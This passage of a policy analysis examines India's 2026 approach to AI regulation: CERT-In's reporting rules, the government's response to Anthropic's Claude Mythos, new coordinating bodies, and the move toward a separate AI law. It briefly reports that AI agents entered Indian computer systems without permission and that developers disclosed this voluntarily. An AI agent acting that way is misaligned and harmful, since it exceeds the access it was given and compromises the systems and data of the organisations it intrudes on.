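CERT-In's 2022 directions require companies, data centres, online intermediaries and government bodies to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Reportable incidents expressly include attacks on AI systems. Failure to comply can lead to up to a year in prison, a fine of up to Rs 10 million, or both.

The six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or hears of it from someone else. The Chennai company noticed nothing, so its six hours began only when it heard of the developer's disclosure. If that took seven months, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs showing what the agent read.

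Operators of critical infrastructure have further duties. The government can declare a computer system protected if it affects infrastructure whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy, public health or safety. A government centre oversees these systems, and MeitY says their operators must have safeguards, monitoring and incident response plans. A bank or electricity company has to meet these requirements whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

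From May 2027 the Chennai company will also risk the DPDP Act's largest penalty if careless security exposes its customers' data. The heaviest penalty that clearly applies would then fall on the company whose records the agent read, not on the agent's developer.

This is less unfair than it seems, because CERT-In found that the weaknesses behind all the recent incidents involving AI agents were conventional. If a company leaves a password in public code, any hacker could exploit it, and fixing the mistake protects customers against every attacker. But duties on operators depend on thousands of organisations, many of them small, doing their work properly, whereas a developer can stop its own agent in one place.

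### What binds a developer before release

No Indian statute requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to test whether the model can hack, report the results to the government or delay a dangerous release. In March 2024, MeitY tried to make platforms seek permission for untested models, but dropped the requirement after two weeks. The February 2026 rules on AI-generated content concern images, audio and video, and do not mention AI agents' access to other people's computers.

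Section 43 of the IT Act makes a person liable for helping someone gain unlawful access to a computer. A victim could argue that a developer did this when its model wrote a working attack for a customer. The developer would reply that it had offered a general service and helped nobody in particular. Even a successful claim could be brought only after the attack.

CERT-In's own powers are more promising. Section 70B of the IT Act lets it demand information from companies and "any other person", and give them directions. It could order a developer to hand over its records of an AI agent's intrusion. Because its functions include forecasting cyber incidents, CERT-In could also try to require security test results before a model goes on sale in India. That would stretch the section, and a developer might well challenge the requirement.

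CERT-In might not need a new direction to require reports of intrusions, because its 2022 directions can be read to cover any company that notices an incident, including the one whose agent caused it. But it called the developers' disclosures "voluntary", which suggests it did not treat them as compulsory. A short direction would make the duty clear by requiring developers to report within a fixed time whenever their agents enter an Indian system without permission. It would also help victims more than a licensing scheme, because they would learn of the intrusion while they still had their logs.

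The IT Act applies abroad, so it covers an American company whose AI agent enters a computer system in Chennai, though an Indian order might be hard to enforce. The Act does not clearly cover the same company's decision to release a model in California.

India's practical leverage is its control over access to its market. In July 2026 the government asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had misused to disable battery-operated vehicles remotely (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Removing an app works when most people get it from two stores, but this approach would do nothing about a model that its developer shares with only a few organisations, or one that hackers have already downloaded.

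A separate AI law would have the same limits. Parliament could make safety testing a condition of selling a model in India, and the largest developers would probably comply to keep their Indian customers. But a hacker abroad could still attack an Indian bank with a model not sold in India.

### The response to Mythos

The issue became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release publicly. *The Making of a Mythos*, an analysis by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

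India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held a meeting on the threat on 23 April and called the risk "unprecedented", according to PTC News' *Claude Mythos threat* (2026). Her ministry asked banks to strengthen their systems and report incidents to CERT-In immediately, according to EnterpriseAM's *India pushes banks to fortify cyber defenses against triggered by Anthropic's Mythos*. These were requests, although the 2022 directions had already made incident reporting compulsory.

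On 26 April CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory that named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 as models able to find flaws and develop attacks on their own (Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026)). The advisory, titled "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks" (Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* (2026)), focuses on possible victims. Section 70B authorises CERT-In to publish advisories, but ignoring one is not in itself illegal.

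By late May the government was testing sensitive financial and public-service software for weaknesses that Mythos could exploit. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) cites unnamed officials as saying that Infosys, whose Finacle software many banks use, was working on fixes. No legal order seems to have required these tests.

On 13 July, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan said India was negotiating with Anthropic and the American authorities for access to Mythos, but that export restrictions stood in the way. In the meantime, CERT-In was using substitutes with about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). By early November, the agency had obtained Mythos for controlled tests with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's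 Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

India negotiated this access, and no Indian law entitled it to the model. IDSA rightly sees unequal access as a danger in itself, because organisations with such a model can find and fix flaws in their systems before others know those flaws exist. Its advice to modernise or replace old systems is sensible partly because India can follow it without anyone's permission.

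The government also offered training. On 30 July Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament about exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, a certification programme in AI security, and guidelines for equipment makers (ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026)).

In early November CERT-In went further and issued guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. They set four tiers of risk and allow no exemptions for start-ups with high-risk or critical systems. But the guidelines do not state which legal provision they are issued under, when they apply or the consequences of ignoring them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). Start-ups therefore cannot tell whether an audit is compulsory. CERT-In could clarify this by reissuing the main requirements as a direction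 under section 70B.

### The coordinating bodies

Under the committee's action plan, new bodies were supposed to handle risks that cross sectors. The table shows the status of those bodies and the related tasks in early December 2026.

| Body or task | Who is responsible | Legal powers | Budget | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance and Economic Group | Ten ministers and senior officials | Can coordinate and issue guidelines; cannot fine or inspect companies | None stated in its terms of reference | Created in April 2026; output unclear |
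| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | MeitY's secretary, academics and industry experts | Advice only | None announced | Created in April 2026; output unclear |
| AI Safety Institute | A network of research institutions | None over companies | No separate figure published | Exists; linked to government-funded safety research |
| Incident database | Not settled | Reporting would be voluntary | None announced | Still planned in February 2026; no known launch |
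| Gap analysis | The governance group | None of its own | None announced | Some work under way by July; no known published version |
| Master circular | The Safety Institute or a similar body | Would explain the law without adding to it | None announced | Still planned in February 2026; no known publication |

MeitY created the governance group in mid-April. IAPP calls it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. In its design for the group, the committee wanted the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair and suggested members from the RBI, SEBI, the telecom and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board. Instead, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group (Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*), and none of its ten members comes from a sectoral regulator. The full list is in Vikaspedia's *India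 establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*.

The home and foreign ministries are missing too, although the committee had suggested including both. The only security seat belongs to the National Security Council Secretariat, which advises the prime minister's security council.

A minister can settle disputes between departments more easily than a scientific adviser can, and a small group may decide faster. But one of the group's tasks is to coordinate the regulators, who are not members. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* stresses that they keep their own roles. The group can therefore only try to persuade the RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator to adopt a common standard for AI.

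The group has a wider job than the committee proposed, as the word "economic" in its name reflects. It must study AI's effects on employment and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". "Defer" is the closest the framework comes to blocking a use of AI, but the sorting depends on factors such as available data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity to handle job losses. The terms of reference do not empower the group to stop a company from deploying a system that the group has marked "defer". Aryan (2026) reported in April, in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, that officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework covering every AI company that offers services in India.

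The expert committee is supposed to supply knowledge that ministers lack. Its members include professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Madras and Gandhinagar, according to Tech Observer (2026). In *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), the state broadcaster News On AIR described the members as coming from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy. The Guidelines had also asked for experts in national security and law enforcement, who would be useful if an AI agent broke into a bank's systems.

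MeitY's secretary chairs the expert committee, according to Digital Watch's *India forms expert committee to support AI governance framework*. The secretary also sits on the group that the committee advises. This makes it easier to pass advice on, but harder for the experts to give the ministry unwelcome advice.

The AI Safety Institute is the obvious body to test advanced models. The committee wanted it to evaluate AI systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. But it has no statutory power to demand a model before release, so it can test only what developers share or what anyone can obtain. Its funding is also limited. The government's 2024 plan for the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, set aside Rs 204.6 million over five years for all work on safe and trusted AI, about 0.2% of the mission's Rs 103.7 billion. It is unclear whether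 the institute has tested any of this year's most capable models. The reported tests connected with Mythos involved CERT-In and software companies.

### The database, the gap analysis and the circular

The committee wanted regulators and other authorised bodies to keep local incident databases in a common format that a national system could search. The system would hold companies' confidential, penalty-free reports and classified intelligence about AI-enabled attacks. By November 2025, the telecom standards body had drafted a format for its own sector. In February 2026, MeitY still listed preparing the groundwork for the national database among its short-term tasks.

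The October disclosures are good evidence for the committee's approach, since developers came forward voluntarily. But they also show its weakness, because the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions and disclosure therefore depended on the developers' honesty and on how closely they checked their own agents. Nobody knows how many other developers found an intrusion and kept quiet, or never looked. Protection from penalties is a reasonable reward for reporting promptly, but it should not extend to a company that hides an intrusion.

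The gap analysis matters most for any new legislation. The committee called it urgent in November 2025, and three months later MeitY still listed it as work to be done. In April the governance group was assigned to study "regulatory gaps, and need for legal amendments", almost the committee's words. By July the government was looking for gaps in the IT Act, only one of the many statutes involved. Without a published analysis, readers of the delayed consultation paper on an AI law will struggle to judge which problems need a new Act and which need only an amendment or a direction from an existing agency.

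The master circular should be much easier to write, because the committee already listed many of the relevant laws in an annexure. It would be most useful to small companies that cannot afford a lawyer for each statute. It could also explain whether the six-hour reporting rule applies to a developer whose own AI agent causes the incident.

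## The move towards a separate AI law in 2026

In December 2025, the Indian government told Parliament that India did not need a cross-sector AI law. In October 2026, it announced that AI's risks warranted one. As of 6 December 2026, it had published neither a bill nor the promised MeitY consultation paper.

### How the government changed its position

The government had sent mixed signals before. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, intended to replace the IT Act, that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". Singh (2025) reports in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* that work on the Act had stalled by December 2025.

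On 16 December 2025, S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, told an industry meeting that the government would avoid a new AI law unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). He said India already had many laws and that he was inclined to "see what we can do with existing law", according to Outlook Money's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*. Three days later, Jitin Prasada gave Parliament's upper house much the same answer. He described it as "in line with the overall approach of Government", according to the Press Information Bureau, so this was official policy and not just an expert committee's advice. His answer appears to be the last formal statement that India did not need a cross-sector law.

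A parliamentary committee was the first official body to suggest that India might need a separate AI law. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) went before both houses on 30 March 2026. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), the committee asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI and age restrictions for certain platforms. A heading by the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) described the panel as calling for a comprehensive AI law, which is a little too strong because the committee only asked the government to explore one.

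Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, went further on 11 June. He told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specifically for AI, because "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. IAPP suggested that the government might still include the new provisions in its long-planned overhaul of that Act. Later that month, Anshu (2026) wrote in a Hindi report for Business Standard that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year.

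On 3 July Krishnan abandoned his December position. He said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the government's initial concerns, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said officials could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when a law would emerge. IAPP reported that on 9 July he said the ministry would consult different groups and begin drafting.

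Vaishnaw has not explained what changed, as EconoTimes noted. The most likely cause is concern about advanced AI models. Krishnan made his July remarks at a cybersecurity event, about ten weeks after the finance minister called the threat from Claude Mythos unprecedented. The dispute over Grok's images in January probably contributed too, because it showed that the law was unclear about AI companies' liability. The IT Act's age can't fully explain the change, since the Act was already old in December.

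MeitY's committee had only postponed a separate AI law, so the government's move towards one is only a partial reversal. But the committee expected officials to find the gaps in existing laws first, and the government announced its preference for a new law without publishing the promised analysis of those laws.

### The promised paper and the delay

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He said it would form the basis for "the regulations on AI", as Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. This left some doubt about whether he meant a new Act, because the government can also issue regulations under existing Acts. He largely resolved this on 23 October, when he said that AI's risks now warranted a law as well as additional regulation. By then he was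 promising the paper only "in the coming weeks", according to EconoTimes.

The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had issued a joint statement about restricting access to their models' findings on weaknesses in cryptography.

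MeitY's explanation is reasonable for the part of the paper on the most capable models, because a proposal written in October could already look inadequate if AI had since become much better at finding weaknesses in encryption. But it is a poor reason to hold back everything else. Whether a chatbot company has safe harbour doesn't depend on the latest model, and neither does who pays when software misses a tumour. MeitY could publish those parts now and consult separately on advanced models. It also doesn't need to have all the answers first, because a consultation paper is supposed to ask questions.

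The deadline may have been unrealistic anyway. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying on 8 October "I will request the department" to produce the paper. This suggests that officials still had much of the writing to do, although they had announced in July that drafting would begin.

Even after the paper appears, a law will take time. MeitY will have to read the comments, write a bill and get the cabinet's approval. Since 2014, government policy has been that ministries publish draft legislation for at least 30 days of comment, although they often skip this step. Both houses of Parliament must then pass the bill, and many of its duties would probably not take effect until the government issued detailed rules. A bill before the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely.

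### What is known about the paper's content

Vaishnaw has described the consultation paper only in broad terms. According to Aryan, he wants it to cover safety and security, a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also listed psychological risks. The New Indian Express called the document a regulation framework in its headline, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), but the minister had promised only a consultation.

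Press reports from July are more specific, though they concern the proposed law, not the paper. Anantam IAS, a civil-service coaching site summarising a story in The Indian Express, reported in *India’s Emerging AI Law* (2026) that MeitY was studying a standalone statute. Ojha (2026) wrote in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी*, another Hindi report for Business Standard, that companies starting new AI services in India might have to follow a broad risk framework.

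| Subject | What officials or the press have indicated | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The paper's main focus | Which systems it would cover, and whether companies would have to test them before release |
| Deepfakes | A major focus of the paper | Whether the government wants a new offence or further duties for platforms |
| Companies' responsibility | Industry should take primary responsibility | Whether this means voluntary measures or legal liability |
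| Safe harbour | Under review in July | Whether AI developers would receive it, and on what conditions |
| AI agents | Limits on their autonomy under study in July | Whether the paper will mention them |
| A person's face or voice | A consent requirement under study in July | Whether it would protect everyone or mainly celebrities |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Under study in July for high-impact uses | Who would run them and which laws they would suspend |

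Nobody outside the government seems to know who would enforce the law, what the penalties would be, or how it would fit with the DPDP Act and the Copyright Act.

The row on companies' responsibility may matter most. The new law might add little to the Guidelines if "primary responsibility" means that companies write their own safety policies, but it could be stricter than anything India has now if companies must compensate people their systems injure. AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the liability of companies developing the most advanced models is a major point of discussion. It also reports that officials want to copy neither the European Union's detailed rules nor the lighter American approach, which leaves a wide range of possibilities.

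Vaishnaw has been clearer about his general method, saying that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law" and that India needs a techno-legal approach. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) called the consultation paper the foundation of such a framework. That approach makes sense for tracing synthetic videos, but no technical tool can decide whether the hospital or the software vendor should pay an injured patient.

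The minister's interest in skills is also hard to connect with a new statute, because the government already pays for training without an AI law.

### The competing proposals

Institutions' behaviour still gives considerable support to Krishnan's December view that India should rely on existing laws. In early June 2026, according to IAPP, the RBI told banks to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to AI-enabled cyberattacks by the end of the month. A new statute could not have produced results that quickly. A month later, the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders that had relied on precedents invented by AI, and told the legal profession's regulator to set up a committee on disciplining lawyers who cite such cases. The law firm AK & Partners argues that courts can already hold companies liable for AI they control.

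*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of the finance ministry's annual economic survey, also recommends "multiple sector-specific approaches under a single vision". This advice concerns AI strategy as a whole, so it does not rule out a new law.

Courts mostly help people who can afford to go to court. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister, and his family. IAPP reported that the judges asked why victims of clearly abusive material needed a court order at all. Ordinary victims have little reason to be satisfied with existing law if even a cabinet minister has to sue.

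MeitY's committee preferred to amend laws one at a time. Nasscom, the main association of India's technology companies, took this approach to copyright in December 2025, when it dissented from DPIIT's proposal for compulsory royalties and asked for an exception that would let developers mine text and data. Such amendments are precise, and the ministry that understands each law can write them.

Changes to existing laws are also slow, because each ministry works to its own timetable. DPIIT's committee said it would finish a second paper on AI and copyright by February 2026. By October the paper was months late, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). MeitY's own paper was late too, so a separate AI law would not necessarily be faster, but it would let the government deal with several gaps in one bill.

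Some members of Parliament want narrow laws on particular harms, such as Shrikant Shinde's bill on deepfakes. Manish Tewari, an opposition MP from the Congress party, has proposed an Online Child Safety Bill that would require platforms to design their services to reduce risks to children. It is not an AI bill, but the same method would suit chatbots, whose harms often come from their design. Tewari also asked the government whether chatbots qualify for safe harbour. The subjects that MeitY was reportedly studying in July would fit a narrow law too, because existing statutes cover them badly.

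Cybersecurity lawyer Pawan Duggal wants a dedicated AI law, mainly because firms can ignore the Guidelines without consequences. The parliamentary committee that suggested a comprehensive law includes opposition MPs such as Saket Gokhale of the Trinamool Congress, which gives the suggestion some cross-party weight, although members don't necessarily support every recommendation. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* argues that comprehensive legislation is overdue and should protect workers. That concern is fair, but workers who lose their jobs to software would probably benefit more from better unemployment insurance than from a law regulating the software.

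Bharti Pardhi, an MP from the governing BJP, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill in December 2025. It would create an ethics committee for AI, require the committee's approval for any use of AI in surveillance, and allow fines of up to Rs 50 million. Pardhi introduced the bill as a private member and the government has not adopted it, so there is little reason to think it shows where enforcement is heading, though Altacit's *AI Regulation in India* (2026), a guide for companies, presents it that way.

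Digital rights groups do not fit clearly into any of these camps. The Internet Freedom Foundation wants enforceable rights against the state's use of AI, and most of these rights would need legislation. The Global Network Initiative has objected to MeitY's draft rules because they would give the executive more control over platforms. Both groups would have good reason to oppose an AI law that gave the government new powers without limiting its conduct.

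### What Parliament could do that ministries and regulators cannot

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* explains that MeitY can currently enforce its rules on AI-generated content only indirectly, through platforms' safe harbour. Parliament could impose duties directly on companies that develop or use AI, whether or not they are intermediaries, and set fines for ignoring them. It could also create crimes, give injured people a right to compensation and set up a regulator with power to inspect companies in every industry.

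A statute can also bind the government. MeitY cannot use the IT Rules to make every police force publish a list of the algorithms it uses. Parliament, however, could require central agencies to do this, and could probably extend the duty beyond them by basing it on citizens' rights over their data.

Most of these changes do not require a separate AI law, because an amendment to the IT Act would have the same legal force. The main argument for a separate law is that some problems do not fit well in any existing statute. For example, Parliament could amend the IT Act to make developers test whether their models can hack, but a duty to test for other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, would be out of place in a law on electronic records and computer crime. Liability raises the same problem, since a developer may supply one model to a bank, a hospital and a recruiter, and three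 ministries could end up with different ideas of what a careful developer should do.

A statute might also replace powers that the government now improvises. In the summer of 2026, MeitY objected to WhatsApp's plan to introduce usernames because it feared that criminals would exploit them. It gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 of the IT Act, and asked it to hold the Indian launch until the ministry had finished consulting, IAPP reported. Parliament never gave MeitY a general power to approve new products. If India wants companies to seek approval for certain AI systems, a law that specifies the systems, the test, a deadline and a right of appeal would be much better than threatening a company's safe harbour by letter.

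### What a new law could cost

The most predictable drawback of a separate AI law is delay. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and its main duties begin in May 2027, 45 months later. If Parliament passed an AI law in December 2027 and the government took equally long to bring it into force, companies would not have to follow its main duties until about September 2031. By then, AI models might have little in common with those the drafters had in mind.

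The prospect of a new law can also delay simpler reforms. A regulator that expects Parliament to act may put off directions it could issue now, and ministries may hold their amendments for the new bill. The RBI does not need a new law to require lenders to give better reasons for refusing a loan, and it would be unfortunate if it waited for one.

Compliance costs depend on how widely the law applies. Suppose four people in Indore make an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. If the law required a risk assessment, an independent audit and a compliance officer for every AI product, they might spend more on paperwork than on the app, whose worst likely mistake is recommending the wrong pesticide. A company with 10,000 employees could meet the same requirements easily and might welcome them because they would keep out smaller competitors. Limiting the strict duties to powerful models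 and dangerous uses would avoid most of this problem, but the drafters would have to define which models are powerful and which uses are dangerous.

Excessive executive power is at least as serious a risk. Indian statutes often leave important decisions to ministries, as the DPDP Act does with its exemptions. An AI law written the same way could let MeitY decide by notification which systems are "high-risk" and exempt the police.

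The ministry's draft rule would bind platforms to its advisories, which suggests little restraint. Each advisory would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and identify the class of intermediaries it covers, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Those safeguards are useful, but the ministry would still decide what its legal basis was. An AI law should therefore require an independent regulator, published reasons and an appeal. Independence will take some effort, given that the Data Protection Board still had no members a year after it came into existence.

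A separate AI law could also weaken prosecutions, because a special offence can displace a more general one, as happened with the IT Act's provisions on obscenity. If the law created an offence of "deceptive use of synthetic media" with a light penalty, a fraudster who had cloned a voice might argue that it displaced the BNS's much heavier penalties for cheating. Parliament could prevent this by including a clause that preserves other laws.

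### Experience in other countries

| Jurisdiction | Approach | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One AI Act, with bans on some uses and strict duties for high-risk systems | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most companies |
| South Korea | One framework act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
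| Japan | One act, passed in May 2025, mainly to promote AI and coordinate policy | None under the act itself |
| United Kingdom | Mainly existing regulators, with targeted changes to other laws | Depends on the law involved |

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of a comprehensive law. The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines* describes it as a single set of rules with strict documentation and penalties for high-risk AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for many of them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. India would face the same problem if it passed a detailed law before deciding how to test for problems such as caste bias.

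South Korea moved faster, and its AI law took effect about 13 months after parliament passed it. The law requires companies to label generative AI and manage the risks of high-impact systems, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. A local representative would be useful in India, where victims and regulators may struggle to enforce an order against a developer abroad. But the Korean fines are too small to deter such a developer, and it is too early to know how well the law works.

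A separate AI law does not have to be strict. Japan's government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but its AI act does not punish a company that ignores the advice. Given Vaishnaw's emphasis on technical solutions and industry's responsibility, India could easily adopt a similar law.

The United Kingdom did not need an AI act to close one of the gaps that remain in Indian law. In 2025 its Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, including with AI, and put the offence in a statute that deals mostly with data. The offence came into force in February 2026. India could do the same by amending section 66E of the IT Act, and the government does not need to finish its consultation paper first.
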